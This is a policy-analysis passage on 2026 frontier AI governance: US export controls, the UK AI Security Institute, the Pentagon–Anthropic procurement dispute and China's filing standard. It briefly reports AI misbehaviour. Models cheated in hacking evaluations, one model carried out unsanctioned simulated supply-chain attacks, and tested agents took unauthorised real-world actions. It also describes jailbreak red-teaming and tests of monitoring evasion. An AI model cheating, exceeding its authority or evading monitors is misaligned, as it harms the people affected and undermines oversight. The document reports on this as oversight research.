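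The comparison with source code is imperfect, because a programmer can learn an idea by reading Bernstein's code, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. A model's answers look more like speech, and the Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information as well as to express it. Legion LegalTech argued that Fable's outputs were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency sanctions powers. But Lutnick had relied on a different statute, which has no such exemption. A government lawyer could also argue that the directive targeted the ability to attack computers, not anyone's opinions.

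The free-speech objection would be far stronger if officials made release depend on the political content of a model's output. The Center for American Progress fears secret demands of this kind, and cites the administration's earlier order against "woke AI". There is no public evidence of such a demand, but outsiders would have difficulty finding out because the framework is secret.

### Should the government be able to block a release?

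Anthropic, the company that lost its models, believes the government should have this power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for it days before the directive. The company repeated the point in a statement on 12 June, but said the power should be part of a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress also wants the government to be able to restrict models temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a vote in Congress to overturn a restriction.

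The case for giving officials binding authority over a model's release is simplest when the developer and the government disagree about how dangerous the model is. Voluntary review works well for companies that would have been careful anyway, but in a disagreement it leaves the final decision to the company that stands to profit from the release.

Many people who accept that argument still object to how the government acted in June. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a commentator who had supported earlier attempts at AI oversight called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Anthropic had no published standard to meet beforehand, and the company said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The Pentagon was also fighting Anthropic in court over its decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense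 Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. In those circumstances, even a sound security decision would look vindictive. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later make it less likely that spite was the whole explanation.

Others oppose the power itself. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and that the government should not be able to switch off a laboratory's products every time someone finds one. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, says the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer networks.

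These objections are persuasive about a narrow bypass that other models could reproduce, but less so about biological weapons. A model that can hack software can also help repair it, so withholding the model hurts security as well as sales. The ability to help a novice spread a disease is much less useful to ordinary users, and people cannot be made immune as quickly as software can be patched. The federal review thus concentrates on hacking, the danger for which delaying a release hurts defenders the most.

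More moderate remedies would meet part of the objection. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the United States has no standard way to evaluate the risks and no proportionate response when it finds them. Officials could, for instance, give a developer a few days to fix a fault, or require it to switch off the dangerous function while keeping the rest of the model available. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a common scale that would score bypasses by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others could discover them. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first measure, because weaker models could do the same. A scale that companies write for themselves should not bind the government, but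 it would have given both sides more precise criteria to argue over in June.

### What Congress could change

The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce clearer authority over foreigners' use of controlled technology through the internet, which would strengthen the legal basis for a directive like the one in June. It would not by itself address the complaints about arbitrary decisions, which concern standards and appeals more than jurisdiction.

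Other bills address frontier models more directly, including the Frontier Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and a proposal from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner. The Center for American Progress describes the first two as early attempts to solve some of the problems it raises, including how to let a president restrict a model without leaving the decision to one person. Any serious bill would have to specify who can stop a release, on what evidence and for how long. It would also need a rule for open-weight models that applies before developers publish them.

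A draft that appeared in the House in June would preempt (override) state AI laws. Companies would gain a single set of rules, but the loss to the public would depend on what Congress put in place of the state laws. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish safety frameworks that deal with biological weapons and loss of control. The federal review is voluntary, and the order behind it names only hacking. If Congress cancelled the state requirements and left the federal review as it is, no American law would require developers to disclose anything about catastrophic risks other than hacking.

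The November midterms shortened the time left for these bills but did not change their status. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the new Congress. Trump could veto a bill that limits his discretion over new models, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

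## Public funding: the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government funds the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within government that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. AISI tests frontier models for dangers such as hacking, help with biological weapons and loss of control, and it pays outside researchers to look for remedies. However, no British law requires developers to let officials test their models, and the government cannot stop the release of a dangerous model.

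### Money, staff and access

DSIT (2025), Britain's science and technology ministry, gave the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years. The ministry meant this to maintain current operations, but it was a small cut at a time when the models the institute tests were improving quickly. In the October 2026 Budget, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the institute spent that evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise to £100 million.

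AISI has more than 100 technical staff, compared with just over 30 researchers in May 2024. Some of its leaders come from the industry it tests, including Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, who used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. The institute has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers worth over £1.5 billion.

Developers let the institute test many models before release. They also let it switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so that testers can measure what the models themselves can do. In 2026 the institute attacked frontier companies' internal monitoring systems to see whether a misbehaving agent could get past them. California's disclosure law does not give officials the right to do any of this.

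### What the money buys

Some of the institute's findings are directly relevant to how governments should write their rules. In July 2026 AISI reported that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Early access to closed models therefore gives defenders less of a head start than it used to.

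The institute has also studied testing itself. It found that limiting how much computing an agent can use during a test changes how capable it appears, and that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. A legislature that prescribed a test method without knowing this could easily get misleading results. In October the institute examined open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but someone who downloaded a model might be able to undo it by fine-tuning. A law that only required filtering could therefore provide less protection than legislators expected.

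The institute's grants pay for longer-term work. The Alignment Project funds research on getting AI systems to behave reliably as people intend. In February 2026 it announced its first 60 projects, and new partners brought its total funding to £27 million, less than half of what the institute itself spends in a year. An earlier programme made 20 awards for research on how society can withstand AI failures, and applicants could request up to £200,000 each.

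### One evaluation from test to response

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to *Cyber Security*, a client note from the law firm Wiggin, the company gave the model only to selected users, including the institute.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which is "capture-the-flag" exercises, where a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises, but Mythos succeeded at them 73% of the time.

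These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack can take dozens of connected steps, so the institute had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

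The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed a second simulation that involved industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack machinery. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a newer version of Mythos has since completed all of the institute's attack simulations.

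Ministers reacted to the first result within days. On 15 April Kendall and Jarvis cited the evaluation in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (2026), and warned that frontier capabilities were now doubling every four months instead of every eight. They asked companies to discuss cyber security at board level, get certified under a government scheme that covers basic defences, and sign up for free warnings of attacks. Ofcom, the communications regulator, passed the finding on to operators of essential services. In October the Budget included £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

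All of these measures were meant to help potential victims. Anthropic had chosen to restrict Mythos, and nothing in the government's response limited what the company could do with the model next. It is hard to know how many businesses followed the advice. The ministers had addressed their letter to companies, but government departments were vulnerable too. In November an attack forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, and the prime minister said AI had probably assisted it.

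The institute has had a more direct effect on developers' safeguards. Starting in May 2025, its testers searched OpenAI's protections against biological misuse for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the protections and the testers tried again. This continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

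### Testing by agreement

That process worked because OpenAI wanted it to. Testing before release begins when a developer offers a model, and the institute can then advise the company or publish its findings, but it cannot order a repair or delay a launch. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models or disclosure of incidents. It also does not guarantee that a company will act when it disagrees with the institute about a danger.

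In September 2026, for example, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. OpenAI was free to ignore the finding, and a less cooperative company could avoid such findings before release by withholding its model. Grants have the same weakness, because the government can pay a university to invent a better safeguard but cannot make a developer install one that slows its product.

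The institute relies on developers' goodwill for access, which might also make it reluctant to embarrass them. The GPT-6 Astra report suggests that it does publish unwelcome results, though outsiders cannot tell what it keeps private. The US government could also cut off the institute's access with another export directive like the one of June 2026.

Testing by public bodies can itself create danger. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents being tested took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in July. The institute then tightened its controls on internet access and monitoring.

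### The law Britain has not passed

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. By early December 2026 the government had not introduced a dedicated bill. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

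The same month, ministers proposed a less conspicuous measure, a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns essential services. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it in that form, British testers may no longer need a company's consent, at least in law.

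The Commons committee's November report lists ten gaps in British law, including no power to halt deployment, no compulsory incident reporting and no adequate controls on models that companies use internally. The committee proposes, among other measures, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He cited a letter from the institute, which is quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham's main response was a plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain hopes to agree while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to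 draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also offered developers independent evaluation by the institute, which they can still decline.

Days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that this agreement would come before any dedicated British law. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, then rejected a law requiring independent tests (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He argued that most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, and that acting alone could cut Britain off from new models. He said this after a week of warnings from the prime minister and the intelligence service MI6 (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

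Reynolds is right that British inspectors would have trouble getting into a laboratory in California. The fear of losing access is harder to assess. The EU has had compulsory powers since August, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed its code of practice. Britain is a smaller market, so a company might be more willing to leave it out. But in October the government proposed a power to test AI companies, which is odd if compulsory testing is too risky for Britain to attempt alone.

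### Testing bodies in other countries

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work with far less money. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, called CAISI's funding "precarious" and put its budget in late 2025 at about a tenth of its British counterpart's, which would be less than £7 million a year. The federation was arguing for a larger national centre, so it had reason to stress the shortage. It also credits CAISI with rigorous evaluations. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed establishing CAISI in law, which would make it harder for a later administration to close.

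CAISI also tests by agreement, but it belongs to the department that imposed the June export controls. Britain has no comparable threat in reserve.

CAISI and the British institute both work on hacking and weapons, but the British institute also studies alignment and whether AI can manipulate people's opinions. Some of CAISI's supporters in Congress value it for assessing the national security risks of Chinese AI. In July 2026 the two bodies jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Germany, which is planning its own institute, signed a statement with Britain in June on cooperating to understand and manage the risks of advanced AI.

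### Spending on safety and spending on capability

Britain spends much more public money on making AI more capable and more widely used than on the institute. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in 2025 that the institute would get £240 million of a £2 billion AI plan, or 12%. The plan also included a twentyfold expansion of public computing for AI research. Separately, UKRI, the country's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI.

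| Recipient | Main purpose | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Testing and safety research | £240 million over four years, plus £120 million from the 2026 Budget |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | Detecting biological threats and developing countermeasures | £165 million |
| UKRI's AI funding | AI research and its practical uses | £1.6 billion over four years |
| Sovereign AI | Support for British AI companies | Up to £500 million, plus £60 million from the 2026 Budget |

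Even with the whole £120 million included, UKRI's AI funding is more than four times the institute's. But the labels are approximate. UKRI's priorities include AI that can explain its decisions and systems that keep a person involved, both of which could improve safety. The supercomputers count as spending on capability, but the institute runs its tests on them. The amounts in each row are also hard to compare, because chips are expensive and a good test may mostly need a few skilled people.

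The largest omission is private money. Developers pay for most frontier research, on both capability and safety, so public budgets are a poor guide to the overall balance. The ratio also doesn't show how much money the institute should have, which depends on whether more would produce useful answers or just more reports, and on whether the institute can hire enough good researchers.

### Who should pay?

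Public funding makes most sense where nobody yet knows what a good rule would require. In its letter to Burnham, the institute said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. A legislature cannot fix that by ordering developers to use adequate techniques, because someone has to invent them first. A company has a limited incentive to pay for research that its competitors can copy, but a government can fund the research and publish it for everyone, including the officials who have to enforce vague legal duties.

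Using taxpayers' money to check a particular company's product is harder to justify. When the institute's specialists spent months attacking OpenAI's safeguards, they did work that OpenAI would otherwise have had to pay for or go without. On this argument, British taxpayers are subsidising some of the world's richest start-ups. American drug companies, by contrast, pay fees towards the review of their medicines, and New York will charge frontier developers for the office that oversees them.

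Supporters of public funding usually argue that it makes testers independent of developers. Testers whom the developer doesn't pay can report bad news more freely, and the government learns about threats to hospitals or power stations from its own staff. This is a good reason for developers not to hire the testers, but it does not rule out funding them through a compulsory levy on developers that the government collects and distributes.

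Voluntary contributions are a poor substitute for a levy. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the £100 million it will receive in public money. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and relying on them could leave the lab dependent on two firms whose models may pose biological risks.

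A levy would need the legislation that Britain has put off. As long as testing is voluntary, a developer billed for it can stop sending models.

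## Procurement: the Pentagon and Anthropic

The British government cannot make a developer accept tests, but like any government, it can refuse to buy the developer's products. US rules for civilian AI purchases cover rights, cost and political bias. The most forceful use of purchasing power against a frontier developer came in 2026, when the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its Claude models.

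### How a government buyer sets terms

Contract clauses bind a seller once it wins the deal. They can specify, for example, who owns the data or what the buyer may do with the software.

Eligibility rules decide who may compete. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret clearance for its facilities. Claude needed separate security approval before agencies could use it for sensitive work in the cloud.

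Exclusion shuts a supplier out of future work. The usual procedure, called debarment, gives the company notice and a chance to answer. Contractors also generally may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000 unless it is for an off-the-shelf product.

### The civilian rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, has issued three memoranda on AI since April 2025.

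M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* summarises it as a push for faster adoption, with risk management for "high-impact" uses. For those uses, according to the National Law Review, agencies must provide trained human oversight, offer remedies or appeals to people affected by AI-enabled decisions, and stop using systems that fall short. They must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI and explain any waivers. These rules would help a veteran if an AI system wrongly rejected their claim for benefits.

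OMB's memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers government purchases of AI. According to AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)*, its main concerns are competition, cost, privacy, intellectual property and vendor lock-in (depending on one supplier because switching would cost too much).

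OMB's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI" by telling agencies to buy language models that give reliable answers free from "harmful ideological biases". Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* lists exemptions, including one for models under free open-source licences. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

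Reducing catastrophic risk is not a stated aim of any of the three. The safeguards in M-25-21 might prevent a disaster if an agency put AI in charge of flood defences, but they cover only the agency's own use of AI. A developer could satisfy all three by selling the government a fair, cheap and politically neutral chatbot, even if its unreleased agents were breaking into other companies.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to write M-26-04 into their procurement policies, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Pentagon had already made a larger change to its own contracts on 9 January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

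### What Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than those for the public. They permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

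Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. It also argued that AI had made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to act lawfully would not be enough. The Pentagon replied that it wanted neither use. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell saying that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate "without human involvement".

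If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed mostly about who decides which uses to allow. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. An officer in the middle of an operation would understandably dislike that arrangement.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude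 Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and challenges under one of them go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., so Anthropic sued both there and in California.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, which dates from 2010 | Section 4713, from a 2018 act |
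| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" covered information technology |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by 2-1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as hidden malicious code. Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms, which does not make a supplier an adversary. Lin also found that Hegseth had not seriously considered milder measures, as the statute requires, and that the wrong official had written the risk assessment. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

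Lin also found two constitutional violations, one of which was retaliation for speech. In its own memorandum, the Pentagon said the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits had been in place for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern in that time. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which officials would not normally tell a company they suspected of sabotage.

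The other violation was the lack of notice. The memorandum cited the risk that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a battle, but the company cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version first. Anthropic could have explained this if it had been asked. By the time of the ruling, the government was relying instead on the risk that a future version might contain hidden flaws, and it conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

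The appeals court started from the broader statute. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. According to 杨's *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, the majority did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, because section 4713 does not require a bad motive.

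Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice for urgent security reasons, and the majority thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond afterwards. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

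The different statutes explain much, but not all, of the disagreement. Both courts considered the Pentagon's memorandum but reached opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon acted. They also gave different weight to the same incidents. In one, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in the military operation, but the chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection. Lin's ruling seems more convincing on these facts. The appeals court has the better argument on the statute's wording, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 when it could have repeated "adversary".

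Frazier (2026) criticises even that argument in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, saying the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's records suggest that it had different threats in mind. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree to rehear this one.

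### When a safeguard counts as a supply-chain risk

The case for the Pentagon is that a military cannot depend on software whose maker keeps control over lawful operations. Thayer (2026) makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, after filing a brief on the Pentagon's side. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, and that its lawyer told the appeals court the government could simply not buy Claude. The label adds control over subcontractors, but Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules seem to provide for that too.

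The appeals ruling could affect safeguards that were not in dispute. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The court noted that Anthropic has stopped Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. If a trained refusal can count as manipulating a product to "deny" its function, an official could treat the refusal to design a pathogen as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon would still have to find the exclusion necessary for national security, and it may never want to make that argument. But CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now know less about what could get them excluded.

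The Pentagon used procurement to push against Anthropic's safeguards, but Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo, Amodei called the safety measures in that deal "safety theater", though he was judging a competitor. When one company refuses a purchase condition, the buyer may find another that accepts it.

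### Buying only from developers that meet safety conditions

Governments could use the same power in the other direction, by buying general-purpose models only from developers that submit to outside tests, contain their agents during internal use and report escapes even when nobody gets hurt.

A procurement contract has advantages over the state laws. It needs no compute threshold, so it could cover the capable Claude models that fall below California's. It could also give officials a right to inspect, which California's law lacks. False promises would cost more as well. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly lies to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss, and a whistleblower who brings the case gets a share of the money recovered.

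The condition would affect the large American developers that sell to agencies directly or whose models are built into contractors' products. It would not affect a developer that sells nothing to the government, or one that keeps its best model for its own research. It would also not cover free open-weight models if it copied the exemption in M-26-04. Removing the exemption could stop agencies and contractors from using a downloaded Chinese model, but it would not stop anyone else.

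Government contracts are also small compared with these companies' other business. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while the company estimated that the full set of bans would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even if its total revenue were only $2 billion, the contract would be at most 5% of it. The same contract would provide up to a fifth of the revenue of a company just over California's $500 million revenue threshold.

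The gap between those figures shows that much of the government's leverage came from frightening other companies away from Anthropic. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, the government's lawyers later gave the court a much narrower reading of the section 3252 designation, under which military contractors could still use Claude for other customers. A lawful safety condition would probably have to rely on this weaker kind of pressure, though contractors might prefer to use one approved model for everything.

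Procurement has even less influence on commercial models when developers make separate versions for the government. Energy Star worked partly because manufacturers had little reason to build one computer for the government and a worse one for everyone else. AI developers already make separate versions. Claude Gov, for national security users, has different safeguards from the commercial model. A developer could meet a condition on the product by making one safer model for the government and changing nothing else. To affect the developer's other models, the condition would have to cover how the company tests and contains all of them.

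A condition that broad might not survive in court if it rested only on the president's authority. In 2021 President Biden required federal contractors' staff to be vaccinated against Covid-19, and several courts blocked the order because it exceeded the president's purchasing powers. Safety conditions are more closely tied to the product being bought than a vaccine mandate is, since an agency has an interest in whether its supplier can control its own agents, but basing them on a statute would still be legally safer.

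A procurement condition also works only if the buyer is willing to go without the product. In April, while the Pentagon's section 4713 label was in force, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model. If officials make exceptions for a company they have called a security risk, they will probably make them for one that is late with an audit. Only a few developers are at the frontier, so excluding one means giving up some of the best tools for finding software weaknesses, and a rival government that sets no such condition might get them instead.

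Agencies could also make opposite demands. A civilian department might require a developer to keep its model's refusals while the Pentagon required the same company to remove them. The developer could sell each a different version, but the Pentagon would have the more dangerous model and the fewest outside checks on it. California's disclosure law would not add such a check, because it excludes risks from lawful federal activity.

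## China's registration of generative AI services

A company in China must get clearance from the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The EU lets a developer release a model without waiting for a regulator's response, and the US federal review is voluntary. But the Chinese procedure mainly tests whether a chatbot's answers are politically acceptable, fair and lawful. The national standard used in the procedure has no category for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Chinese officials discuss those dangers in other, non-binding documents.

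### How a company gets a filing number

Seven Chinese central government agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. The measures cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an interface that lets other companies' software call the model.

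Article 17 also requires an assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the measures do not define. A chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people clearly fits, but a tool that retouches product photographs might not.

1. The provider assesses the safety of its service, normally against the national standard. It can do this itself or hire an outside evaluator.
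2. It applies through the CAC's local office. A service with its own model needs a filing with the national regulator. An app that simply calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a local registration.
3. Once the service is online, the provider must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.
4. Officials can inspect the service later and require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms.

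Article 17 uses only the term "filing" and does not mention refusal. In practice the filing works as an approval, because a provider that needs a filing number cannot lawfully launch without one. The measures apply the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, to violations. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked.

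By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator added 133 filings in September and October, or about two a day. At that rate, officials are unlikely to spend several months studying each model, as British testers did with OpenAI's safeguards. The same notice records a change to only one existing filing. Developers update their models far more often, so most updates apparently are not submitted to the regulator. Under the standard, providers are to reassess important updates in-house.

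### Question banks and pass marks

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its introduction says that it supports filing and registration, so an applicant who ignored it would take a risk. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, universities and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft it.

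The provider builds three banks of test questions and updates them at least monthly:

| Test | Size of bank | Questions drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers safe? | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 for people to check, and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of listed risks |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
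| Does it answer what it should? | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

Because of the last test, a developer cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question. The bank must include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, as well as gender, age and health.

The provider also has to check its training data, and may not use a website or other source if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy information". It must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week.

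An appendix lists the 31 risks that the tests look for:

| Group | Risks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| "Socialist core values" | Subverting state power; harming national security or the national image; separatism; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence or obscenity; false and harmful information; other banned content | 8 |
| Discrimination | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health or other trait | 9 |
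| Commerce | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; unfair competition; other violations | 5 |
| Personal rights | Harm to health; misuse of someone's likeness; harm to reputation; harm to honour; breach of privacy; misuse of personal information; other rights | 7 |
| Reliability in sensitive uses | Grossly inaccurate answers; unhelpful answers | 2 |
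| Weapons, cyberattack or loss of control | | 0 |

Of the 31, 29 concern content, rights and commerce, and the other two concern reliability. Many are ordinary deployment harms that American and European law also addresses, but the political ones are different. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which compared the risk categories of governments and AI companies, describes Chinese pressure on companies to avoid content such as "subverting state power" as censorship.

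Promoting terrorism or endangering national security is the closest item on the list to a catastrophic risk. An official could reasonably put bomb-making instructions under one of these, or under "other content prohibited by laws". But the category covers what a text promotes, and a dry, accurate protocol for growing a dangerous virus doesn't promote anything. The standard also requires providers to look for software vulnerabilities and hidden backdoors, which protects the model from attackers but doesn't show whether the model could attack someone else.

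Even if the list were longer, the pass marks would be a poor fit for catastrophic risk. A model can give 100 unsafe answers in 1,000 and still pass the first test. That rate may be tolerable for rude remarks about people from a particular province, but a single accurate answer could be enough for someone making a nerve agent.

Averaging across topics makes this worse. The standard requires at least 50 questions on terrorism and extremism in the bank of 2,000 (2.5%) and at least 20 in the refusal bank of 500 (4%). If the banks met only these minimums, a model could fail all of those questions and still be expected to pass both tests, provided it did well on everything else. Officials could still object, because the standard separately requires a model to refuse obviously extreme questions.

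It is also unclear how strictly these requirements are applied. Editors at CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, doubt that its stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

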